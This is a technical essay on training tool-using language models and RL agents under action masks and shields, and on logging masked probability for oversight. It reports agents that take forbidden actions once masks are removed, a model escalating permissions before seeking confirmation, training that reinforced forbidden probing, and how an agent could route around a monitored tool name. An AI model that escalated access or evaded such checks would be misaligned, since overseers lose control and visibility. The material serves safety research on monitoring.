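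Tests with different mixtures of the two rewards fit this explanation. The smallest model wrote `THERE-DESC`, a similar error, 33 times per 2,000 test sentences with only the direct reward and 140 times with only the reverse reward. But the direct reward favours generic outputs. On a task of finding names in text, a model trained with it alone left empty 23.7 per cent of the fields that should have had an entry, up from 8.6 per cent before training.

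The argument is weaker for the loss, where the log-probability determines only the direction of the update rather than scoring the output. The advantage determines the update's sign and size. Tuccio and colleagues also test their models under the grammar, always choosing the most probable legal token. Lowering an illegal token's logit can't directly change that choice, so the extra term has no obvious benefit for the result they measure.

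The table shows the original and trained models' scores on a scale from 0 to 100. The score for glosses is BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation, and the other two are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall.

| Task | Model size | Original model | Original model with beam search | GrammarRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign language glosses | 1B | 34.2 | 39.0 | 57.0 |
| | 3B | 62.8 | 66.3 | 68.6 |
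| | 8B | 61.1 | 63.2 | 75.4 |
| Classifying abstracts | 1B | 38.4 | 38.5 | 39.4 |
| | 3B | 44.2 | 45.7 | 49.2 |
| | 8B | 47.8 | 51.2 | 56.0 |
| Finding names | 1B | 43.5 | 59.0 | 57.8 |
| | 3B | 68.1 | 81.9 | 81.2 |
| | 8B | 75.2 | 85.7 | 78.7 |

All models are Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. GrammarRL beat the original model in all nine settings, by 9.8 points on average, and beat beam search on two of the three tasks. But Tuccio and colleagues trained each configuration only once. Their other tests vary the reward mixture, number of samples and beam width, but none replaces the full-policy loss with a masked one. The results show that training with full-policy log-probabilities can work on short structured outputs, but not that it works better than the masked gradient.

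One term in the loss may even favour illegal tokens. To keep the model close to the frozen one, the loss adds

$$\beta\left(\log \pi_\theta(y) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\right)$$

for each output *y*, with β = 0.02. The frozen model's part has no gradient. As written, the term therefore lowers the log-probability of every output with the same weight, however close the two models are. If the outputs came from the full policy, these pushes would average to zero. Since they come from the masked policy, the average is −β times the gradient of log Z, which raises the illegal tokens. The weight is small, but the push always has the same sign. A trainer can avoid this by multiplying the difference by the gradient of the log-probability, as a proper estimate of the KL divergence does, and by using the same policy for sampling and for the penalty.

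### Recommendation models

Some recommendation systems are also trained under a mask. A generative recommender writes the identifier of the next product or video as a short sequence of tokens, and a mask restricts it to identifiers that exist. The permitted sequences form a trie, a tree in which each path from the root to a leaf spells out one identifier.

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration of Reinforcement Learning in Generative Recommendation Models*, generate candidates with beam search under such a mask. They show that the gradients of several common training objectives, including GRPO, share the form

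$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_j} = \alpha\left(\pi_j - \mathbb{1}[j = o]\right)$$

where $z_j$ is the logit of token *j*, *o* is the token in the candidate, and α has the same sign as the advantage. Nothing in the formula removes the illegal tokens. If the software follows it, a candidate with a negative advantage raises the logit of every illegal token in proportion to its probability, as in the four-action example.

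Negative advantages were the main source of instability in their experiments. On a dataset of Steam game reviews, all five competing objectives collapsed in each of three runs, with validation accuracy falling sharply and not recovering. On another dataset, the collapses coincided with spikes in the size of negative updates relative to positive ones. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to importance ratios, which can grow without limit when the advantage is negative. They did not test whether illegal tokens contributed.

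The paper's own method, GBPO, limits the updates by dividing each token's probability by a cap that depends on the model's current confidence. It never collapsed in the Steam runs, and its accuracy was close to the best any competitor reached before collapsing.

GBPO would also treat forced tokens differently. In its token-level version, a forced token with a full-policy probability of 0.1 gets an upward push of 0.9 times the advantage after a success, but a downward push of only 0.1 times the advantage after a failure. With two successes and six failures in a group of eight, the pushes on a shared forced token would add up to 2 × 0.75 × 0.9 − 6 × 0.25 × 0.1 = 1.2, whereas under GRPO they cancel. GBPO would therefore teach the model the grammar's syntax even though the syntax does not affect success. This is a calculation from the GBPO formula, and the main GBPO experiments used a version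 that works on whole sequences.

In *Beyond Fixed Depths and Widths*, Liu, Collins and colleagues (2026) train a 1.7-billion-parameter language model in a similar way. Their system, BONSAI, describes each product with keywords and arranges them in a trie with few branches near the root. After supervised training, beam search produces ten candidates for each user. In GRPO, a candidate receives a reward of 1 if it matches the product the user chose next. The formula for the importance ratio contains no mask.

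Reinforcement learning improved one measure of accuracy by about 6 to 10 per cent over supervised training alone. Most of the gain came from products with long identifiers or several valid identifiers. Liu and colleagues tested the shape of the trie and the value of the two training stages, so their results can't show whether a masked loss would have done better.

Constrained decoding can leave many steps nearly forced. In the trie of an earlier system for beauty products, the first level had 1,114 branches on average, the third 1.70 and the fifth 1.04. The model almost never had a choice at the deepest levels, so much of the update there under a full-policy loss would teach it the grammar rather than what to recommend.

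Beam search selects probable sequences instead of drawing them at random, so its candidates follow neither the masked policy nor the full policy. Neither gradient is then exact, and the extra term no longer cancels even with an exact baseline. Tuccio and colleagues saw a possible sign of this problem when they widened the beam from 3 to 10 during training. The smallest model's score on glosses fell from 57.0 to 47.0, although only one of the four candidates came from the beam.

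### Dropping forced tokens from the loss

A trainer can also give forced tokens a weight of zero. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Dialogue Policy Optimization via Cognitive-State Transition*, do this for agents that offer emotional support, ask for donations or negotiate prices. At each turn, the agent chooses a strategy, such as asking a question or proposing a price, from a fixed list and then writes its message.

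The trainer excludes the formatting tokens that the software forces from policy-gradient updates. It computes the probabilities of strategy labels over only the permitted labels, under both the old and the new policy. For the message, it uses the whole vocabulary because no grammar constrains the text. The trainer therefore updates each sampled token under the distribution that produced it, which keeps the importance ratios consistent.

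The strategy and the message also get separate advantages. The strategy's baseline is the expected result before the agent chooses, and the message's baseline is the expected result given the chosen strategy. With Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, reinforcement learning raised the average result on a scale from 0 to 1 as follows:

| Task | Before reinforcement learning | With separate advantages | With one shared value estimate |
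|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | 0.582 | 0.624 | 0.549 |
| Donations | 0.420 | 0.460 | 0.380 |
| Price negotiation | 0.440 | 0.491 | 0.389 |

When Ma and colleagues replaced the separate estimates with a shared one, training made the agent worse than before on all three tasks. This suggests that it matters which tokens get credit for a result. The experiment doesn't test how to treat forced tokens, since every version excluded them.

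If the trainer already uses the masked gradient, excluding forced tokens changes only how GRPO averages over the response. In the eleven-token `clean_folder` call, excluding them raises the weight of each of the four free tokens from 1/11 to 1/4. The change is much smaller when the call is part of a long response.

If the trainer uses full-policy probabilities, excluding forced tokens removes the harmful updates at forced steps but not at other steps. It also makes the update drop abruptly when a step becomes fully forced. Suppose the full policy gives `folder` a probability of 0.098, the fragments `f` and `fo` 0.001 each, and illegal tokens the remaining 0.900. The step isn't forced, because the model could spell the key in three ways, so `folder` stays in the loss. Its full-policy gradient is 0.90, nearly the largest possible, whereas a fully forced token would get no update. The masked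 gradient is only 0.02 here and has no such jump.

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on the language model of that name, describes a training method that adjusts advantages token by token, based on detected errors. In successful rollouts, tokens flagged for errors get no reinforcement, and their share goes to the other tokens. In failed rollouts, flagged tokens get a larger penalty and the others a smaller one. A developer could also flag calls that a shield blocks, so that successful rollouts would no longer reinforce them. Forced tokens should get no update in either case, because the model didn't choose them.

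### A separate loss on forbidden tokens

A trainer can teach the full policy to avoid forbidden tokens by adding a loss of −λ log Z at each masked step, with a fixed weight λ > 0. This loss lowers forbidden logits regardless of the rollout's reward. Its gradient on each forbidden logit is λ times the token's probability, so it shrinks as the token becomes unlikely. At a forced step, the loss is −λ log *p*, the ordinary supervised loss for the only legal token, weighted by λ. The trainer already has the logits and the mask, so computing Z takes little extra compute.

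As a side effect, the loss raises each allowed logit in proportion to the token's masked probability, which strengthens whichever allowed token is already most likely. In Ana's example, it raises `overwrite_file` by 0.54 and `ask_user` by 0.36, each multiplied by λ and the step size. If λ times the step size were 1, one update would raise the masked probability of overwriting from 0.60 to 0.64, even though no result had favoured overwriting. A small λ limits this, and the reward can correct it if the scoring procedure penalises overwriting.

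Another problem arises when the mask depends on information the model can't see. If Ana's harness forbids deleting a log because a program is still using it, but the prompt doesn't mention the program, the model can't learn the condition and would instead learn to avoid deleting logs in general.

The closest published example is in the *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), which describes Kuaishou's video recommender. The report finds that reinforcement learning made the model produce many more identifiers that match no video, and attributes this to negative advantages. When an update lowers the probability of a legal token, that probability moves mostly to the token the model already prefers. Other legal tokens can then become as improbable as illegal ones, so the model struggles to tell them apart.

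The developers added a format reward to counter this. They pick some of the generated identifiers at random, give the legal ones an advantage of 1 and discard the illegal ones. This keeps the format signal positive regardless of recommendation quality. OneRec also continues supervised training alongside reinforcement learning, which similarly stabilises training.

This reward is closely related to the loss on log Z. If the samples come from the masked policy and every one has an advantage of 1, the average full-policy gradient is the gradient of log Z, because the gradient of the masked policy's log-probability averages to zero. A developer who samples under a mask can therefore compute this quantity directly instead of estimating it from samples. OneRec's samples include illegal identifiers, so it doesn't test the reward in combination with a mask.

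A developer could also train the model to follow the schema without a mask. According to Tuccio and colleagues, Schema Reinforcement Learning, which Lu and colleagues introduced in 2025, takes this approach. A validator checks each output against a JSON schema and gives it a fine-grained score for how well it complies. Training includes both valid and invalid outputs, so ordinary policy gradients apply and no token needs special treatment.

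Tuccio and colleagues object that the comparison gives a weak signal when most outputs are invalid. If only 2 per cent were valid, about 85 per cent of groups of eight would contain no valid output. If validity were scored as 1 or 0, those groups would provide no training signal, which is a reason to award partial credit. The approach also requires the model to write forbidden calls during training. With dangerous tools, that is safe only if the validator checks each call before the harness runs it and recognises every call that could do harm.

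## What does a model learn about forbidden actions if it never takes them?

A model that trains under a mask with the masked gradient gets no direct signal about forbidden actions, so it may take them as soon as a developer removes the mask. Training without a mask provides that signal, but the agent has to take harmful actions to get it, and it can also learn to avoid those actions in situations where they would be right. Experiments with game-playing agents show both problems. For language models that call tools, the evidence is mostly indirect.

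A masked agent may learn little about a forbidden action. In Ana's three-tool example, the full policy gives the forbidden `delete_file` a probability of 0.90. Suppose that asking earns more reward than overwriting, and that training continues until the masked agent asks 95 per cent of the time. If each logit is a separate parameter, this training raises the `ask_user` logit, lowers the `overwrite_file` logit by the same amount and leaves the `delete_file` logit unchanged. Without the mask, the trained agent would still delete the file 80 per cent of the time.

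In a neural network, updates to shared parameters would also change the `delete_file` logit, but no reward would ever correct it. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) draws the same distinction for constrained decoding, whose guarantees cover what the decoder can emit, "not what the model prefers".

### Agents that lose their masks

The µRTS agents that resumed commanding invalid units once their masks were removed are one example of this dependence. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tested it in a two-player version of the game Snake. A player wins by eating all the apples of its colour first or by cutting off the other snake. At each crossing, the shield estimated the risk of a collision in every corridor and blocked those that were too dangerous.

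The researchers trained four agents with deep Q-learning and a reward that encouraged risky attacks. One had no shield and one had an ordinary shield. The other two had "informed" shields, which also gave the agent a penalty of 100 points for each blocked move, without carrying out the move. Each agent then played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with one:

| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
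|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield | 698 | 906 |
| Shield and penalties, strict risk limit | 776 | 919 |
| Shield and penalties, loose risk limit | 741 | 925 |

With the shield on, the four agents did about equally well. Without it, the agent that had been allowed to crash during training was clearly the best. The penalties resemble a separate loss on forbidden tokens, since both discourage an action that the agent never carries out. In this experiment, the penalties closed less than half of the gap. The researchers suggest that the agents found them hard to interpret because a blocked move was often several steps away from the collision it might have caused. They don't report how much the results varied between training runs, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

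A developer can also remove the shield during training. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) compared switching it off after 1,000 episodes with applying it less and less often. In both cases the agent kept much of its advantage, because it had already found the rare reward while the shield was on. With gradual removal, it performed about as well as an agent that kept its shield. It still broke the safety rules at times, though far less than an agent that had never had a shield. With real tools, each violation would do real damage, so removing the shield during training belongs in a sandbox.

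The dilemma disappears if the mask is permanent. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that an agent can train as if a permanent safety filter weren't there and still reach, in the long run, the best performance the filter allows. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts it as a benefit that a shielded agent can concentrate on its task without having to learn how to avoid danger. If the shield failed, however, that agent would have no strategy for avoiding danger.

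### How unmasked training suppresses useful actions

Letting the agent try every action can hurt learning even when invalid actions do no damage. Zabounidis and colleagues illustrate this with a corridor that ends at a staircase. The agent reaches its goal by walking right and then choosing `descend`, which does nothing in the rest of the corridor. Whenever the agent tries `descend` too early, it wastes a turn, and the training update makes the action less likely. The same parameters also compute the policy at the staircase, so `descend` becomes less likely there too. By the time the agent arrives, it may have almost stopped trying the action it needs. Zabounidis and colleagues call this valid action suppression.

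Their theory describes a policy whose logits are linear in a set of features:

$$z_a(s) = \phi(s)^\top w_a$$

Here φ(*s*) is the list of features that the network computes from state *s*, and $w_a$ holds the weights for action *a*. If the corridor has the features (1, 0) and the staircase has (0.8, 0.6), an update that lowers the logit of `descend` by 1 in the corridor also lowers it by 0.8 at the staircase. If the staircase had the features (0, 1), the update would have no effect there.

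The theorem is about an action *a* that was invalid in every state the agent has visited, and a new state *s\** where it is valid. It requires two conditions. In every visited state, the invalid action must be strictly worse than the best valid one. The features of *s\** must also overlap with those of the visited states, so that the quantity

$$\kappa_\tau = \eta\, \phi(s^*)^\top\, \mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\pi_\tau(a \mid s)\,|A(s,a)|\,\phi(s)\right]$$

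is positive at every update τ, where η is the learning rate and *A* the advantage. If all *n* actions start out equally likely, the probability of *a* in the new state after *T* updates satisfies

$$\pi_T(a \mid s^*) \le \frac{e^{-K_T}}{n}, \qquad K_T = \sum_{\tau=0}^{T-1} \kappa_\tau$$

The proof shows that the average update changes an action's logit in proportion to its probability times its advantage, which is negative for an invalid action. Because the features overlap, this change carries over to the new state, where it lowers the logit by κ. The changes across all actions sum to zero, so the denominator of the softmax can't fall below its starting value. The probability therefore shrinks at least as fast as the exponential of the action's logit. With 43 actions, the starting probability is 0.023, and a $K_T$ of about 5.4 is enough to lower it to 0.0001.

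The theorem makes the suppression exponential only in $K_T$, although Zabounidis and colleagues describe it as exponential in the number of training steps. Each step increases $K_T$ in proportion to the probability that the action still has in the visited states. As that probability falls, $K_T$ grows more slowly, so the decline can be much slower than exponential in the number of steps.

An entropy bonus keeps an action's probability at or above $\exp(-r_{\max}/(\beta(1-\gamma)))$, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward, β the weight of the bonus and γ the discount. One agent in the experiments used β = 0.01 and γ = 0.99. Even if the largest reward is only 1, this lower bound is e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which gives no practical protection.

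The experiments used Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions and nine floors, a simpler version of it with 17 actions, and a small dungeon called Corridor-5 with 11. In Craftax, `descend` is valid only when the agent is on a ladder and has killed eight monsters on that floor. An unmasked agent's probability of choosing `descend` when it was valid fell from 0.023 to below 0.0001 within 50 million steps and stayed below 0.01 for more than 100 million. Early in training, fewer than 15 per cent of the actions this agent chose were valid. In Corridor-5, the probability of opening a closed door when next to it fell from 0.09 to below 0.001. For masked agents, both probabilities stayed between about 0.5 and 1.

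Suppression mostly delayed learning. After a billion steps in Craftax, the best type of unmasked agent had an average return of 43.9, close to the masked agent's 45.6. In Corridor-5, both reached the maximum return, but the unmasked agent needed 84 per cent of its training to get there, while the masked agent needed 63 per cent.

### Teaching a network to predict its mask

Masking prevents the suppression but leaves the network with little reason to recognise when an action is valid. Zabounidis and colleagues measured the correlation between the network's internal activations in states where an action was valid and those in states where it was invalid. With a mask, the correlation stayed near 0.8 or higher. They then added feasibility classification, in which small extra outputs are trained to predict from the same features whether each action is valid. The true mask supplies the labels at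 every step, so the network doesn't have to try invalid actions. The correlation fell to about 0.4, although for `descend` it was still 0.65 to 0.7 early in training.

The agent can then use its own predictions as a mask when the true one is missing. The table shows average returns in Craftax for the largest type of network, over four seeds:

| Training | Run with true masks | Run without true masks |
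|---|---|---|
| No mask | 43.9 | 43.9 |
| Mask only | 45.6 | −0.9 |
| Mask and predictor, standard loss | 45.0 | 21.2 |
| Mask and predictor, weighted loss | 48.8 | 43.2 |

The weighted loss focuses on the actions for which a wrong prediction would change the agent's behaviour most. It doubled the return without true masks, because errors about actions the agent would never choose do no harm.

Zabounidis and colleagues report that losing the true masks lowered their agent's score by 2 per cent, but they compare its score of 43.2 without them to the 43.9 of an agent that never had a mask. The first agent scored 48.8 with true masks, so losing them lowered its score by about 11 per cent. The predictor also did not always help when true masks were available. With the simplest type of network, the agent with a predictor scored 28.7, while the agent with only a mask scored 30.4.

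The collapse to −0.9 may be overstated. The paper reports it in the column for predicted masks, although that agent had no trained predictor. If an untrained predictor supplied arbitrary masks, the score would be weak evidence of how the agent performs with no mask. The µRTS agents in Huang and Ontañón's experiment kept part of their skill when the masks were removed.

The unmasked agent also learned more than Zabounidis and colleagues suggest. Its features for `descend` separated to a correlation of about 0.3, lower than with the classifier. They call this a by-product of the collapsed policy, but the agent later scored 43.9 without any mask, so it must have learned when most actions were useful. In another test, an agent trained with a predictor but no mask did as well on predicted masks as one trained with both. The mask's lasting benefit was that the agent did not have to take invalid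 actions while it learned.

For dangerous actions, a predicted mask is a weaker safeguard than a true one. The predictors were right 99 per cent of the time, but for an action that is hardly ever valid, always predicting "invalid" would score about as well. At that error rate, about ten in every thousand decisions about whether a file is safe to delete would be wrong.

### Does a pretrained language model have the same problem?

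The theory applies only partly to pretrained language models, because it assumes fixed features and an agent that starts with no preferences. A pretrained model starts with most of its probability on a few sensible calls, so the softmax denominator can shrink and the last step of the proof fails. The mechanism doesn't need a uniform start, though, because an update on one prompt changes the parameters that the model uses on every other prompt.

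The condition that invalid actions are always worse is a bigger obstacle. In Craftax, an invalid action has no effect and earns no reward, but a forbidden tool call may be the quickest way to finish the task. Unmasked training could then reinforce the call rather than suppress it, as happened with the probing OpenAI found in its training run. Suppression is a risk mainly for calls that fail or that the trainer punishes.

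Penalties can have a similar effect on language models. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that strong penalties on tool use early in training can discourage exploration, so that models learn to avoid tools altogether instead of learning when tools help. If Ana punished every deletion, her agent might also stop deleting files it should delete.

The effect of a reward can also generalise too broadly. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) finds that agents trained by reinforcement learning start to call tools because of superficial cues in the prompt. Adding such a cue to tasks that didn't need the tool raised unnecessary calls by up to 39 per cent. This happened only when the agent could already use the tool reliably. An extra reward, based on another language model's judgement of whether each call was necessary, suppressed the habit without reducing performance.

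Tool calls also share tokens, so an update from one call can affect others. If every call opens with the same tag, for example, an update that punishes one bad call also lowers the probability of the tag in good calls. Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, traced sudden failures to jumps in the probability of a few control tokens, which broke the structure of the calls. The models could still use the tools, but the broken format hid this. Mixing in supervised training made learning more stable, though the models then did worse on unfamiliar formats and content.

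Unlike the agents in Craftax, a language model can read its rules in the prompt. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025), Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B made no meaningful progress in chess training unless the prompt listed the legal moves. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) reports a smaller effect in tic-tac-toe, where a fine-tuned model's average return fell from 0.75 to 0.45 without the list. These models used written rules well, but trial and error did not make up for missing ones.

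Ana could therefore write "never delete files" in the prompt and apply the mask as well. The pretrained model would probably follow the instruction most of the time from the start. But under the mask, ignoring the instruction doesn't lower the reward, so the reward would do nothing to preserve the habit of following it while training changes the rest of the model. Whether the habit survives would have to be tested.

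No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained a tool-using language model under a constraint and then tested it without that constraint. Tuccio and colleagues come close, but they always tested their models with the grammar constraint on, and their tasks were not tool calls. They note that changing the grammar would require retraining.

In the missing experiment, which would be simple, researchers would train copies of one model on the same tasks, some under a mask and some with a check that refuses forbidden calls, and then run them all in a sandbox where dangerous tools are simulated. Counting forbidden calls with and without the rule in the prompt would show how much each model had learned. Feasibility classification could also be adapted by training extra outputs to predict from a language model's activations which tools the mask permits. The mask would again supply the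 labels, so no separate labeling would be needed, but this remains untested for tool calls.

### Attempts that leave no record

Developers who use only a mask also lose the record of blocked calls that a check after generation leaves in the rollouts. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) shows what such a record can reveal. It tested several language models on a task in which, for example, changing permissions on a production system before getting confirmation could lead to harm. A shield blocked forbidden calls and asked the model to choose again. Without the shield, the share of unsafe episodes ranged from zero to 84.7 per cent across the models.

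For each model, the researchers report how many proposals the shield blocked per 100 executed calls and which calls they were. One model with 3 billion parameters tended to raise its permissions before asking for confirmation. When the shield blocked this, the model went back and asked, and its success rate rose from 3.3 to 38.7 per cent. With a mask, the model might have asked for confirmation just as often, but nobody would have known that it favoured the wrong order.

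Good behaviour under a mask does not replace this record. In *Auditability Is Not One Property*, Liu (2026) extracted rules of behaviour from the logs of eight agents that had learned to balance a pole on a cart. The agents' rules overlapped considerably, but in new situations the agents chose the same action only 51.4 per cent of the time, about as often as chance. The task was simple and the agents ran without masks, but the result gives reason not to infer what an agent would do in new conditions from a summary of what it did in old ones.

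### Logging the probability that a mask removes

The sampler could recover part of the lost record by logging 1 − Z, the full policy's total probability of forbidden tokens, at every masked step. The sum over many steps is the expected number of forbidden choices that the mask prevented. If 1,000 of Ana's rollouts reach the step where the full policy gives `delete_file` 0.90, the logged values would add up to 900 expected deletions prevented. A rising total during training would be a warning, much like an increase in blocked calls.

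Using 1 − Z for oversight is a proposal, and there seems to be no published test of it. *Repair, Not Improvement* measures the same quantity, which it calls "masked mass," to study how a grammar over tool names affects accuracy in small Qwen3 models. Masked mass above about 0.48 predicted how much accuracy a question lost, but lower values did not.

Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, call Z, the probability that the full policy gives to the allowed tokens, the feasible mass. They show that log(1/Z) is the KL divergence between the masked and the full policy at one step, and that the expected sum of these terms is the divergence between their distributions over whole outputs. They also identify a serious weakness of 1 − Z as an alarm, which is that a low Z often means only that the grammar required a quotation mark or a field name where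 the model would have written ordinary text. In their example of a JSON answer to an algebra question, Z was close to zero for the first tokens, though the question was harmless.

Ana could separate format from safety with two masks. One allows the names of all the tools that exist, and the other allows only the permitted ones. The share of well-formed choices that her safety rule forbids is then

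$$1 - \frac{Z_{\text{permitted}}}{Z_{\text{all tools}}}$$

The following invented figures show how much this can matter:

| | Agent that favours deletion | Agent that favours plain text |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of `delete_file` | 0.45 | 0.01 |
| Probability of permitted tools | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Probability of everything else | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 1 − Z | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Forbidden share of tool names | 0.90 | 0.10 |

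The corrected measure distinguishes the two agents much better than the plain one. With an engine as fast as XGrammar, computing a second mask at each step would add almost no time.

The log has to cover every token of a tool's name. In the example where `delete_folder` is permitted and `delete_file` is not, the token `delete` is legal, so 1 − Z is zero at that step. It rises to 0.99 at the next step, where the mask forbids `_file`. *Repair, Not Improvement* measured only the first token, and only from the most probable candidates, so its figure is a lower bound.

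*Decode-Time Grammars* records the number of tokens that the mask allows at each step, on a logarithmic scale. This measures how much freedom the mask leaves, but it ignores the model's probabilities, so it can't show which tokens the model would probably have chosen without the mask.

Even a complete log of 1 − Z would have large gaps:

- It covers only what the mask forbids. If Ana's agent deleted a file through a shell, 1 − Z would stay near zero.
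- It covers only the situations that the masked agent reaches. The log would show that the agent favoured a forbidden call, but not what it would have done with the result.
- It can't tell a careless habit from a plan. A refused call usually comes with arguments, which show what the agent was trying to delete. A high probability on the first tokens of a name doesn't.
- It can lose its meaning if the trainer optimises it. A loss on log Z pushes 1 − Z down directly, so a low value might then mean only that the agent avoids the forbidden name and reaches the same result through a permitted tool.

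Ana could cover some of these gaps by occasionally running the agent without its mask in a sandbox with imitation tools and comparing its calls with the log. If the logged probability of deletion is low but the unmasked agent often deletes files, she would know not to rely on 1 − Z alone.
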